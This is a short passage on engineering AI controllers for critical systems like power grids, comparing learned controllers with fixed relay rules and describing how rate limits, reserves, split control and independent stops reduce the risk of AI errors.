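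Even where automation is justified, AI should be compared with the best alternative, which may be a fixed rule. A relay that disconnects customers when the voltage drops is as fast as a learned controller and much easier to test. AI would have to offer something the relay can't, such as choosing which districts to disconnect so that fewer people lose power. Even then, the relay could stay in place as a backup.

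An owner whose system combines speed, irreversible harm, wide reach and no independent stop can make it safer without removing the AI, by changing any one of the four. A rate limit gives people more time, a reserve supply makes the damage easier to undo, and dividing a region between controllers that share no model or sensor reduces the reach of each error. An independent stop that catches 99 percent of the errors reduces the number that get through by a factor of 100, and it may be far easier to build than an AI that makes 100 times fewer mistakes.
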